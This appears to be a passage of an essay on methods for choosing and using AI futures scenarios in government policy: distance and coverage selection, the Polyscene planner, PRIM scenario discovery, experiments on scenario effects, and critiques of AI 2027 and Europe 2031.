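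Suppose a minister will read only three of the five scenarios. The max-min rule selects Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, whose closest pair is 12 apart. Choosing by the highest average distance would instead select Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, which average 13.3 apart even though two of them are only 9 apart.

With so few candidates, anyone can check every possible set by hand. The 13 combinations on the first British shortlist would have made 1,287 sets of five, which a spreadsheet can handle. But all 15,625 combinations of six five-point scores would make nearly 8 quintillion sets of five, so a computer needs a shortcut. A common one starts with the two scenarios that are farthest apart, then repeatedly adds the scenario that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set. This is fast but can miss the best answer. For the minister's three, it starts with Slow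 Burn and Take-Off and adds either Open Frontier or Augmented Growth, which leaves the closest pair only 9 apart. It helps to run the search from several starting points and keep the best result.

### What the British set leaves empty

The British set covers both ends of the scale for each of the six uncertainties, but it leaves out some combinations. Only Take-Off scores 5 for capability, and it also has the lowest score for security and ties for the lowest for cooperation.

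A distance measure can find such gaps by testing scenarios that nobody has written. Take a future that scores 5 for capability, 5 for distribution, 1 for security, 1 for adoption, 1 for labour displacement and 5 for cooperation. It lies 11 from its nearest neighbour, Slow Burn, so it is further from all five British scenarios than any of them is from its own nearest neighbour. (With the annex's access score for Slow Burn, the figure is 12.)

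That future may still not make sense. Under the office's definitions, many countries have AI that outperforms experts, anyone can afford it, and it often escapes control. Yet governments have agreed on common standards, firms supervise AI closely, and few people lose their jobs. This could happen if, after several disasters with freely available models, insurers stop covering firms that let AI act unsupervised and frightened governments sign an agreement on common standards, while criminals go on using the models.

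The scenario's weak point is wide access, because governments frightened enough to agree on standards would probably restrict the models first. Changing the distribution score from 5 to 1 makes the scenario easier to believe. In this version, a few companies hold a system that outperforms experts, nobody trusts it, and governments agree to control it tightly. This version is also 11 from its nearest neighbour.

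Of the 64 combinations that use only 1s and 5s, just one more is as far from the British set as the other two, and none is further. It scores 1 for capability, distribution, security and adoption, and 5 for labour displacement and cooperation. This describes a world in which mediocre AI that firms hardly trust has replaced large numbers of workers. The formula rates this incoherent scenario as highly as the other two, so either the coherence check has to come before the distances are calculated or a person has to look at the result.

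The formula also understates the difference between Take-Off and a version of it in which the AI does what its operators want. Changing Take-Off's security score from 1 to 5 and leaving the other scores alone gives a scenario only 4 away from the original. A max-min rule would reject it as a near-duplicate, even though a government would face very different problems in it. One uncertainty can matter more than the other five together, and a sum of differences reflects that only if someone weights the uncertainties.

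### Equal weights are a choice

Giving each uncertainty the same weight is less neutral than it looks, because it depends on how the team drew up its list. If capability counts double, the closest pair of British scenarios changes from Transformation Economy and Take-Off to Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which have the same capability score.

Splitting an uncertainty has a similar effect. The office now scores job losses separately from adoption, so the two together account for a third of the possible distance. If they share a single weight, three pairs of scenarios tie as the closest: Slow Burn with Open Frontier, Slow Burn with Augmented Growth, and Transformation Economy with Take-Off. A team could make any set look broader by splitting an uncertainty on which the scenarios already differ.

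Subtracting scores also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. For capability that seems unlikely, since the last step might be the one at which AI no longer needs people for research. As a precaution, the team can repeat the calculation with several sets of weights and prefer scenarios that do well in most of them. If one scenario drops out whenever security counts for more, the team should settle how much security should matter before returning to the calculation.

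### Distance, coverage and consistency

*Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (Tietje, 2005) offers three ways to pick a few scenarios from combinations whose consistency experts have already rated: an optimisation to find efficient scenarios, a distance indicator for whole sets, and a short selection algorithm. Tietje tried them on a large case study from the Swiss university ETH and took the similarity of the chosen scenarios as evidence that the approaches were valid. This is fairly weak evidence, because all three used the same ratings and could agree even if those ratings were wrong.

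A common objection to choosing scenarios by distance is that it can leave out things the experts wanted to include. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, describe both Tietje's method and one that Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort published in 2016 as maximising the distances between the chosen combinations. They point out that such methods may leave some states of a factor out of the final set. For example, the minister's three scenarios, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, score 3, 4 and 4 for adoption, so the set whose closest pair is furthest apart has no future in which adoption is low.

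Seeve and Vilkkumaa therefore put coverage first. Their method rates every combination for consistency and keeps the best 1,000 or 10,000. It then finds the smallest set of these that together include every state of every factor. If several sets are equally small, it selects the one whose least consistent member has the highest consistency rating. This selection task is a weighted version of the set cover problem in mathematics.

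An earlier method from 1997 also looked for the smallest cover but ignored consistency, so it could produce many equally good answers, some containing futures that are barely consistent. Seeve and Vilkkumaa used their own method in a project for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization. They also built a tool that plots the surviving combinations as points on a flat map, so workshop participants can see which are close together. Officials are more likely to trust a selection they can see, and they may also notice an area of the map with no points.

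Covering every state doesn't guarantee breadth, though. If each of six factors is either low or high, any scenario and its exact opposite are enough to cover every state, like the calm world and the race in the cross-impact example.

A stricter test is to count how many combinations of two extremes the scenarios include. Six uncertainties form 15 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, such as top capability with top security, for a total of 60. The five British scenarios include all 12 single extremes but only 14 of the 60 combinations, partly because they use many middle scores. Six well-chosen scenarios could include all 60, but some of the combinations would be incoherent. A team can still go through the 46 missing combinations in an afternoon and ask whether it left each one out for a reason.

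The same kind of audit can show that an established set has gaps. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg worried about sets in which every scenario stays close to business as usual, and about sets that mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. They proposed choosing sets that are as diverse as possible by a mathematical measure. When they applied their method to the storylines behind the UN climate panel's emissions scenarios, they found that the storylines were less diverse than they could have been.

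More encouragingly, Carlsen and Talebian later found that the scenario sets they assessed were fairly diverse. But they also saw a possible trade-off, since each added scenario can cover more of the range or merely repeat what the set already contains. For AI, a sixth scenario at a distance of 4 from Take-Off would add little by this measure, but the obedient version of Take-Off shows that the measure can understate what such a scenario adds.

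Despite these differences, the methods have much the same aim. Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki describe the methods of Tietje, of Lord and colleagues, and of Seeve and Vilkkumaa as seeking a small number of scenarios that are as plausible and as diverse as possible. These methods don't take the scenarios' intended use into account.

### Counting endings with Polyscene

Measuring the distance between futures compares only how they end up. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) presents a program that also builds the chain of events leading to each future. It uses methods from automated planning, the branch of computer science that finds sequences of actions leading from one situation to another.

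The analyst writes down the events that could happen, what each one requires and what it changes. She lists the actors and what they want, and chooses a few drivers, whose final values define an ending. She also sets the maximum number of events in a story. The program then searches for the largest set of stories in which no two have the same ending. It doesn't measure how different the endings are, so it treats two endings that differ on one driver the same as two that differ on ten.

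Several rules exclude bad stories. Events must connect with one another, and an actor may do something only if it serves that actor's aims, responds to another actor or prepares a later move. At least one thing the organisation cares about must change by the end, and the ending must differ from what the organisation expects. The analyst can add rules about what can't be true together.

A simplified version of Shell's position in 1972 shows the effect. The drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the region. With a limit of three events, the program can build 14 stories, counting one with no events, and two of them satisfy the rules. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. The program finds these two by turning the events and rules into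 logical statements and passing them to a solver called clingo, which returns one story for each ending in a single search.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program by setting its start date back to 1 January 2021. They gave it six countries (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States), 65 kinds of event, and relations between the countries estimated from a week of news. There were 15 drivers, one for each pair of countries, recording whether that pair was at war. With a limit of five events, the program found eight endings in about eight seconds on a laptop. Five of the 15 pairs were at war in at least one ending.

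Three of those five pairs had fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the ten pairs that the program left at peace went to war. Picking five pairs at random would have included all three only about 2% of the time.

The result is less impressive when compared with the starting data alone, which already rated seven pairs as tense or hostile. All three wars were between pairs in that group, so listing the seven would have missed none of them. The researchers also built the model after the wars. Although the starting data came from before 2021, hindsight could still have influenced which events and rules they wrote.

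The budget of events per story limits the range of endings. There are five endings with four events, eight with five events, nine with six events and 11 with seven events. In June 2025, the war in Ukraine and the fighting between Iran and the United States were happening at the same time. No story with five events includes both conflicts, but one with seven events does.

The program did worse on a second subject, the disruption of shipping routes. It found the closure of the Suez Canal and the diversion of ships around it. It missed the factories that halted production in January 2024, because a halt results from a longer chain of late deliveries and empty warehouses. It also couldn't show that the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail, because the model didn't include a railway.

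Abdelwahed and colleagues did not apply Polyscene to AI, but it could help with futures that a coherence check tends to remove. If a panel thinks that fast progress and a working treaty don't go together, an analyst can ask for a chain of events that leads to both. For example, a serious accident might lead two governments to open talks, one of them might offer inspections, and the other might accept in order to keep its access to chips. A minister can dispute each step in that chain, which she can't do with a row of scores.

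Someone would have to write the list of events first. For wars, the researchers had a standard classification of what states do to one another, but for shipping they had none and assembled 17 kinds of event from five sources. An AI team would also have to assemble its own list, and its choices would limit what the stories could include. If the list doesn't include a company publishing a model's weights, that won't happen in any story.

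A team would also have to switch off Polyscene's rule that every ending must differ from what the organisation expects, which the program lets the analyst do. With that rule on, Polyscene never returns the kind of surprise-free scenario that Wack learned to include, even though a policy can fail in that future too.

### Choosing by consequence

All of these methods choose scenarios before anyone tests a policy. Robust decision making, which Lempert and other researchers developed at RAND, starts with the policy. Analysts run it through a computer model thousands of times, with different assumptions in each run, and look for what the failures have in common. This step, called scenario discovery, turns the failures into scenarios. Analysts then change the policy and repeat the process.

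Suppose a labour ministry plans a fund to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. The ministry decides what would count as failure, say people waiting more than a year for a place on a course. It lists what it doesn't know: when AI can do most remote work, how quickly firms adopt it, how long the courses take, and how many people find work without help. It gives each unknown a range rather than a best guess. A computer draws 1,000 combinations of values spread across those ranges and works out the waiting time for each, and the plan fails in 200 of them.

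A list of 200 failures is hard to learn from. The patient rule induction method (PRIM) looks for a simple description of where the failures lie. It starts with a region that contains every run. It then considers trimming the top or bottom of each range, removing perhaps 5% of the remaining runs, and makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures. It repeats this step with the runs that are left. The method is called patient because its steps are small, so one unlucky cut does little damage. At 5% a time, shrinking 1,000 runs to 180 takes about 33 cuts.

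Two measures show how good a region is:

coverage = failures inside the region / all failures

density = failures inside the region / all runs inside the region

A region with high coverage accounts for most of the failures. In a region with high density, the plan nearly always fails. The two usually pull against each other, as these invented results show:

| Conditions that define the region | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
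|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Most firms adopt AI within three years of its arrival | 450 | 190 | 95% | 42% |
| The same, and courses take more than 18 months | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| The same, and AI arrives before 2030 | 60 | 58 | 29% | 97% |

The third row is probably the best place to stop. Its two conditions describe three-quarters of the failures, and the plan fails in five out of six runs that meet them. The last row has slightly higher density but loses most of the coverage.

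The ministry might not have expected the third row to leave out AI's arrival date. In this example, the fund fails when fast adoption is combined with slow courses, and that can happen whether AI arrives in 2029 or 2039. A ministry that wrote three scenarios called Slow, Medium and Fast would have varied the arrival date, which hardly affects the result. From the PRIM result, it can write a scenario in which firms replace their office staff within three years while colleges still teach two-year courses. It might also shorten the courses and run the model again.

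To explain the other 50 failures, the analysts set aside the 180 runs and apply PRIM to the remaining 820. They might find that most of the 50 involve a recession that cuts the fund's budget, which would give the ministry a second scenario with a different cause. Each scenario in the finished set then represents a separate way for the plan to fail.

### What the percentages depend on

An 83% density is a share of computer runs, not an 83% chance of failure, and the ministry chose which runs to make. If it had drawn most of the courses from the longer end of the range, the density would probably have been higher, even with nothing in the world changed. To turn the density into a probability, someone would have to say how likely each combination of values is.

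The definition of failure also matters. In some futures people wait more than a year under any plan the government could afford, so analysts learn little about this plan from those runs. They can use regret instead, the gap between how a policy does and how the best available alternative would have done in the same future. If the ministry's fund leaves 300,000 people waiting and the best alternative leaves 290,000, the regret is only 10,000, and the ministry has little reason to change its mind. If the alternative leaves 50,000 waiting, the choice of policy matters a great deal.

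PRIM can also find patterns that arise by chance, especially when there are many unknowns and few failures. To check for this, the ministry should draw another 1,000 combinations and test the same region on them. If the density falls from 83% to 40%, the description fitted chance patterns in the first sample.

Scenario discovery is an established tool in environmental planning, but nobody appears to have published an application to AI policy. The most likely reason is that AI policy lacks a model people trust. River engineers can calculate how a reservoir responds to a dry decade, but no comparable model links AI capability to adoption, jobs and government revenue.

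This makes the method harder to use, but a modest version seems feasible. The retraining example needs only a date for the technology, a curve for adoption and a count of course places, which fit in a spreadsheet. However, the structure of the model can decide the result. If adoption always follows capability in the spreadsheet, no run can show what happens when powerful AI goes unused. The ministry could build two versions, one in which firms adopt AI as soon as it works and one in which insurers delay adoption for years, and look for failures in both.

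### Votes, distances or failures

Experts who vote can weigh factors that no formula includes, such as whether a minister will take a scenario seriously. But they usually vote for scenarios one at a time, while breadth depends on the whole set. Suppose 20 experts have five votes each. Two similar scenarios about runaway AI might get 16 votes each, because almost every expert wants one such scenario in the set. A scenario in which powerful AI goes unused might get four votes and be left out. The final set would then include both runaway AI scenarios and leave out the more unusual one, even though no expert wanted that result.

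It would be better to have the experts vote on complete sets of scenarios. With 13 candidates, there are 1,287 possible sets of five. The team could measure the distance between the two most similar scenarios in each set, then shortlist the ten sets where that distance is largest, requiring any two shortlisted sets to differ by more than one scenario. The experts would then choose among sets that are all reasonably broad.

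Distances between scenarios are most useful for choosing a set that different readers will share. The Government Office for Science wants its scenarios to serve as a common baseline across government, and it could not use any single policy to identify the futures that matter to the Treasury, the health service and the armed forces. The drawback is that distances don't reflect which differences matter to each reader.

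Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the closest British pair, are a good example. In both, only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work, so a retraining scheme would face much the same problem. A department that wants AI to run the electricity grid would get opposite answers, since the systems are mostly safe in one scenario and secretly hostile in the other. A finance ministry would also see a large difference in economic growth, which none of the six scores measures. Unemployment and falling wages cancel out almost all the expected growth in Transformation Economy, while in Take-Off the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom. Adding growth as a seventh uncertainty would move the two scenarios further apart.

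Choosing scenarios in which the policy fails is the better method when one department has one expensive decision to make. It would have included the obedient version of Take-Off if the policy failed there, however similar that future was to another. But it covers only dangers to the policy being tested, so the scenarios may be of little use to anyone else, or to the same department after it changes its plans. The set is also gloomy, with no example of a future in which the policy works and could perhaps do more.

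The two criteria can be combined. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, start from the many scenarios a simulation can produce and select a few that reveal where policies are vulnerable and also differ from one another. They applied this method to three African river basins. Without the diversity criterion, a team might pick five similar scenarios that all describe the same failure.

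For AI, a team without a simulation could do a rough version of this by hand. Suppose 48 combinations of six low-or-high uncertainties have passed the team's coherence check. Officials judge whether a proposed licensing law would fail in each, which takes four hours at five minutes a combination, and decide that it would fail in 14. Twelve of the 48 combinations have widely available models and poor security, and the law fails in 11 of those. Those two conditions describe the failures with a coverage of 79% (11 of 14) and a density of 92% (11 of 12). The team writes one scenario from that group and one from the three failures outside it, then uses distance to choose the rest of the set from the combinations in which the law works.

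The officials would make these judgements using their usual assumptions about how companies and criminals behave. People who wrote the law should not be the only ones to decide where it fails. If a second group that includes some of the law's critics finds 25 failures instead of 14, the extra 11 are the first place to look for scenarios missing from the set.

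## What happens to the range when scenarios are read and used

Readers can take away a narrower range of futures than a scenario set contains. They may skip the futures they find unlikely, or remember only the most vivid one. Even those who read every scenario may keep their original opinions. Researchers have rarely tested whether scenarios broaden anyone's judgement.

### Experiments with students

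*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgement. All three tested students, and the two that measured confidence contradicted each other.

Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students choose a strategic issue, forecast figures such as profit margin or market share, and give a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts over five decades, on matters such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who used one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students may have widened their ranges because they had thought about the question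 twice. They also knew their subjects better than the undergraduates did, which may be another reason the two studies' results differed.

The third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf (2013), tested framing bias, the tendency to judge the same facts differently when they are described as a gain rather than a loss. An official with this bias might support a policy that "protects 70% of office jobs" and oppose one that "loses 30%". Scenarios reduced the bias, and the students also rated their decisions as better. This effect is useful, but a person who is not swayed by wording can still consider only one future.

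Schoemaker thinks scenarios widen people's ranges by using one mental error to counteract another. People tend to set their ranges too narrowly. They also commit the conjunction fallacy, in which they rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its story required the same break in relations.

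Merely imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and each group then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. But in a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, people who tried to imagine catching a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms thought themselves less likely to catch it.

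Suppose an official is sure that AI will become able to do most remote work between 2030 and 2034. Reading one vivid story set in 2028 and another set in 2042 might widen her range at both ends. If she reads only the 2028 story, its vividness could move her whole range earlier without widening it. And if the 2042 story is too sketchy to picture easily, it might make a late date seem less likely than it did before. The slow scenarios in a set therefore need as much detail as the dramatic ones.

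### Experiments with experts

Phadnis and colleagues ran three field studies with experts, including company owners, transport executives and government planners. American transport agencies had invited these experts to one-day workshops to help choose investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years.

A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They then read one of three or four scenarios, spent the morning discussing it with others who had read the same one, and answered again. After lunch they watched videos of all the scenarios, heard how the other groups had judged the investments, and answered a third time.

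The experts changed many answers without becoming more or less confident overall. At an ocean port, 70% of answers changed between the first round and the last, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a state transport department, 55% of answers changed, and the overall pattern of confidence again stayed the same.

Whether experts became more or less favourable to an investment after the morning session depended on the scenario. When an expert's group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of changed answers at the port became more favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable. Experts who had been certain at the start changed 37% of their answers, about half the usual rate.

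In the third study, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% after the experts saw several scenarios. The share favouring the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%.

This is the best evidence in the four papers, but it has weaknesses. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many answers would have changed anyway when busy people filled in the same questionnaire twice. The experts' votes also determined which investments counted as useful, so the link between usefulness and approval is partly circular. The statistical tests in the third study treat 351 answers from 27 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

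### How far this carries over to AI

The shift towards flexible options is the result most likely to carry over to AI policy, because AI policy also involves expensive commitments under uncertainty. A hospital group that has read several AI scenarios might prefer a two-year software contract to a ten-year one. But the freight experts spent a full day on their scenarios, with videos and guided discussion, so an official who reads scenarios alone on a government web page may shift less.

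The results for experts who were certain are a warning for AI, where some people hold very firm views about timelines. If a minister is sure that AI progress is about to stop, or about to speed up dramatically, one scenario exercise probably won't change her mind much. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that scenarios for senior people may need much fuller arguments about how each future could come about.

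None of these experiments compared a broad set with a narrow one, so they can't show that breadth matters to readers. A government could test this quite cheaply by randomly assigning officials to receive no scenarios, a Slow, Medium and Fast set, or a broad set. Everyone would then list the ways a draft law might fail, and give low and high estimates for ten AI statistics due to be published within a year. If the officials given the broad set found more distinct failures, and more of the published figures fell inside their ranges, the broad set had helped. Wider ranges alone would not be enough, since anyone can make a range wide enough to include almost any figure.

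### A health department's three scenarios

In its 2026 update, the Government Office for Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Office's five scenarios. The department kept three: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It treated high AI capability as given because it thought the strategic question was how Britain would deploy, govern and gain from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It also wanted futures that put the whole system under pressure.

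The department then extended the three scenarios further into the future to make them more extreme. It examined their effects on the health and care systems, patients, staff and equity. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

A reasonable case for this choice is that a small study can learn more from futures that strain the health service than from one in which little changes. The budget seems to have been small. Stotles' *DHSC:FGO:AI Futures deep dive*, a contract notice apparently for the same project, gives a value of £50,000. But the notice also requires two or three actions that would help the department deploy "transformative AI", so the slow futures may have been ruled out before anyone compared the scenarios.

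The department's first reason sounds like a judgement about relevance, but it contains a forecast. A future without advanced AI is irrelevant to a health service only if it is very unlikely. Here is what the selection did to the range of scores:

| Uncertainty | All five scenarios | The three kept |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1–5 | 3–5 |
| Access | 1–5 | 1–3 |
| Security | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Adoption | 1–5 | 4–5 |
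| Labour displacement | 1–5 | 2–5 |
| Cooperation | 1–5 | 1–5 |

The department meant to hold capability fixed and let adoption vary. But the two rise together in the British set, so selecting for high capability also removed nearly all the variation in adoption. The department rewrote the scenarios for health, so its versions may vary more than these scores suggest.

Slow Burn, one of the two omitted scenarios, is the one in which public opposition keeps AI out of some uses in healthcare. A market crash wipes out many start-ups, possibly including a hospital's software supplier, and the health service still needs most of its staff. In Open Frontier, the other omitted scenario, freely available models make countries such as Britain less dependent on American companies, while attackers generally outpace defenders. Open Frontier bears directly on the department's questions about whether Britain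 should build or buy its AI and how to avoid being locked in to one supplier.

The department could have restored much of the range, while keeping its assumption about capability, by adding one scenario in which AI outperforms most doctors at diagnosis but hospitals hardly use it.

### One detailed story

Some of the most widely read accounts of AI's future tell one story rather than present a set of scenarios. *AI 2027* follows one race between AI companies, with two endings. Its title suggests a forecast for 2027, but in a joint statement with rival authors, its writers all gave median dates for strong AGI that were at least three years later. A reader who remembers only the title will be more confident about the date than the writers are.

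The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, and all AI research becomes public. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a recommendation, not a prediction, but they recommend only the plan's adoption, and what happens afterwards is their prediction of its effects. For example, a reader commenting on their launch post quotes a footnote in which the average person's wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That figure depends on the agreement, a condition that is lost when someone cites it simply as a forecast.

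Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that most proposals for AI policy fail a test they call scenario scrutiny, in which someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story where the proposal succeeds. "The great powers should agree to slow down" is easy to support in the abstract, but anyone who writes it as a story has to decide who inspects the data centres, what happens when one side hides a project, and what the companies do in the meantime. The group's website has separate supplements on verification, covert projects and the plan's assumptions, so writing the story seems to have made the group address such questions openly.

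Detail does not expose every gap, though. One reader, Csaba Tóth, commented that the story appears to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race with China towards superintelligence. He also thought it odd that the government never takes over the AI companies. The British set comes close to this in Take-Off, where the leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership and the state controls who gets access. Anyone reading the two scenarios side by side would have noticed Tóth's second point at once.

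### Europe 2031 and its premises

Europe 2031 is a five-year story by a small group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors. A professional writer, Tom Chivers, made it engaging. It begins with Europe holding 5% of the world's AI computing power and America holding 80%. By 2031, the continent can become an American protectorate, turn to China or fade into irrelevance. Among other things, Europe 2031 proposes that Europe host 15% of the world's AI computing power by that year, built in partnership with American cloud companies.

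Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, objects that the recommendations depend on a chain of assumptions, most of them hidden in the story. Four of these are that AI will transform the economy within years, that nobody will find a cheap way to match the best models, that Europe's own models are too far behind, and that Washington and Beijing will ban open models. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The 80% is an illustration, but the conjunction fallacy suggests that readers of a well-told story will overestimate the combined probability.

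Her second objection is that the story shows only one of two possible mistakes. The choice can be set out in four boxes:

| | Access to American models proves vital | It proves unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| Europe builds on a vast scale | Europe gains bargaining power, if the Americans honour the deal | Europe has spent billions and depends more on three American companies |
| Europe does not | Europe declines, as in the story | Europe has saved its money and electricity |

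*Europe 2031* vividly describes the bottom-left box, and Kaltheuner says it leaves out the top-right, where electricity demand would be large. She calculates that the 15% target would require 55 gigawatts of capacity, up from about 2 today, and use around 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than all of Germany consumed in 2024.

Kaltheuner also describes the effect on readers. She writes that within weeks, the question in closed meetings changed from how Europe could achieve sovereignty to how it could get access to the leading American models at any cost. But after nearly every meeting, someone told her privately that they wanted to understand the matter better. If she is right, people agreed partly because they did not want to object in the room, which is a good reason to collect answers privately before the discussion.

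This is one participant's impression, and the story may not have caused the shift. Europe was already outside the group with early access to Claude Mythos, an AI model that its developer withheld from the public because of its cyber capabilities. That alone could have made officials worry about access. Not everyone agreed, either. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that AI researchers at a conference in Leuven in June quickly dismissed the plan for American-owned data centres.

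The authors acknowledge some of this. Europe 2031's *About* page says they "almost certainly got things wrong" and invites criticism. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, Juijn defends the American partnership as a trade-off and says that ideally the data centres would be European-owned and run on sustainable power. But readers who finish the story and skip the questions and answers will miss most of these qualifications.

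The dispute partly supports the case for detail. Kaltheuner could work out the electricity bill only because the authors had named a target and a year rather than calling vaguely for "more investment". Detail therefore helps a critic who is looking for weak points, but it makes the story more convincing to everyone else. Scenario scrutiny also tests whether a plan can succeed in a world its authors chose, and a plan that passes could still be a disaster in a different world. *AI 2040* does compare its plan with four others, but these are different American responses to the same problem of superintelligence, and they don't cover a world in which superintelligence was never close.

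A single story is therefore safer to read alongside a contrasting one that is equally detailed. *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a possible contrast in which advances at the leading companies leak so easily that imitators stay close behind, and losing access to the newest American models does Europe little harm. Open Frontier already describes a similar world. An official who read it alongside *Europe 2031* could have seen how much the argument in *Europe 2031* depends on open models disappearing.

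### Whether to attach probabilities

The OECD and the Government Office for Science both decline to say how likely their scenarios are. Forecasters object that readers then supply their own probabilities without writing them down or defending them. The health department, for example, treated high capability as given, which in effect gave the two slow scenarios a probability close to zero without anyone having to justify it.

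Readers may also estimate probabilities by counting scenarios. Three of the five British scenarios have AI that can do most remote work by 2030, so someone who gives all five equal weight will put the chance of that at 60%. That figure reflects only how many scenarios the office wrote about each trajectory. The office could encourage this mistake by saying that certain pressures drive rapid adoption "in most futures", meaning most of the futures it considered.

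There are good reasons not to assign probabilities to the scenarios. Forecasters would want the probabilities to add up to 100%, but these scenarios overlap, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of several. Take-Off, like any detailed story, has almost no chance of coming true in every detail. The outcome also depends on what governments do, and the British scenarios deliberately leave out British policy. Finally, a minister who sees that a disaster has a 5% chance may stop reading, even if preparing for it would be cheap.

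Most of these problems go away if teams assign probabilities to events instead of stories. The three British trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off, overlap less than the five scenarios do. A team could define each trajectory by a measurable threshold and publish each expert group's estimate of its probability, without averaging them. A statement such as "Estimates of the chance that progress slows run from 10% to 45%" would preserve the disagreement in a form a minister can use.

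Some decisions require less than that. Suppose the health department could save £40 million by training fewer radiologists, but would have to spend an extra £200 million on temporary staff if AI did not replace them. On average, the cut loses money if the chance of that outcome is above 40/200, or 20%. Two experts who put the chance at 30% and 70% disagree widely, but both should oppose the cut. If their estimates were 10% and 45%, they would know that they needed to settle whether the chance was above 20%.

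### A stress test that uses every scenario

The Government Office for Science advises departments to test a policy against all five scenarios, asking what would help or hinder it in each, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. Suppose a health ministry plans to train a third fewer radiologists and sign a ten-year contract with an American company whose AI reads scans. The results might look like this:

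| Scenario | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Public opposition keeps AI out of many hospitals, and there are too few radiologists |
| Open Frontier | Free models read scans as well as the expensive service, and attacks on hospitals increase |
| Augmented Growth | The AI works, but staff still check most scans, so some of the savings disappear |
| Transformation Economy | The AI works almost alone, and the supplier can raise its price because few rivals exist |
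| Take-Off | The AI reads scans superbly, but nobody can verify that it is safe to rely on |

With only the last three scenarios, the ministry would probably add a price cap and a safety inspection. It would miss the shortage of radiologists, the hardest failure to repair. British radiologists need about five years of specialist training after their first posts as doctors, so a ministry that notices the shortage in 2031 can't fix it before 2036.

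The freight workshops suggest a way to ensure that every scenario is considered. The ministry can give each one to a separate group for a morning, including the scenario that senior staff find least likely. In the workshops, each person divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in their group's scenario, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. The groups then met to find investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. The ministry should include flexible versions of its plan among the options, such as a contract it can leave after two years. It should also ask everyone for their private judgement before and after the exercise, to see whether anyone changed their mind.

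Shocks can widen the test further. The Government Office for Science suggests asking what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped, or something unexpected occurred. One of its example shocks is universal support for shared safety standards. A ministry could add this shock to the Transformation Economy scenario, which has the lowest score for cooperation, to see whether its plan depends on rivalry between states.

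If the ministry still decides to leave a scenario out, it should write down why and which decisions the omission applies to, so that an official who finds the study two years later can see what it didn't test. The ministry might write, "We left out Slow Burn because this study is about pressure on the system. We think Slow Burn has a 15% chance, and two of eight people put it above 30%. Nobody should use this study to justify cutting staff. We will bring the scenario back before any decision on training places."

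### Signposts and revision dates

A signpost is an observable event or measurement that shows which scenario the world is approaching. The April 2026 review of AGI forecasts by Sarma and colleagues calls for observable triggers of this kind. The Government Office for Science asks departments what they would need to measure, but leaves the thresholds to them. Its scenarios contain some usable numbers, such as an 18-month lag between open and closed models in Transformation Economy. The other thresholds here are illustrative:

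| Measure | Low reading | High reading | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months by which open models trail the best closed ones, end of 2027 | Under 6: towards Open Frontier | 18 or more: towards Transformation Economy | Length of the AI contract |
| Share of hospital scans that AI reports without a doctor's check, end of 2028 | Under 5%: towards Slow Burn | Over 50%: towards Transformation Economy | Number of training places |
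| Length of office project that AI usually completes alone, end of 2029 | Days: progress has slowed | A month or more: progress has continued | Size of the retraining budget |

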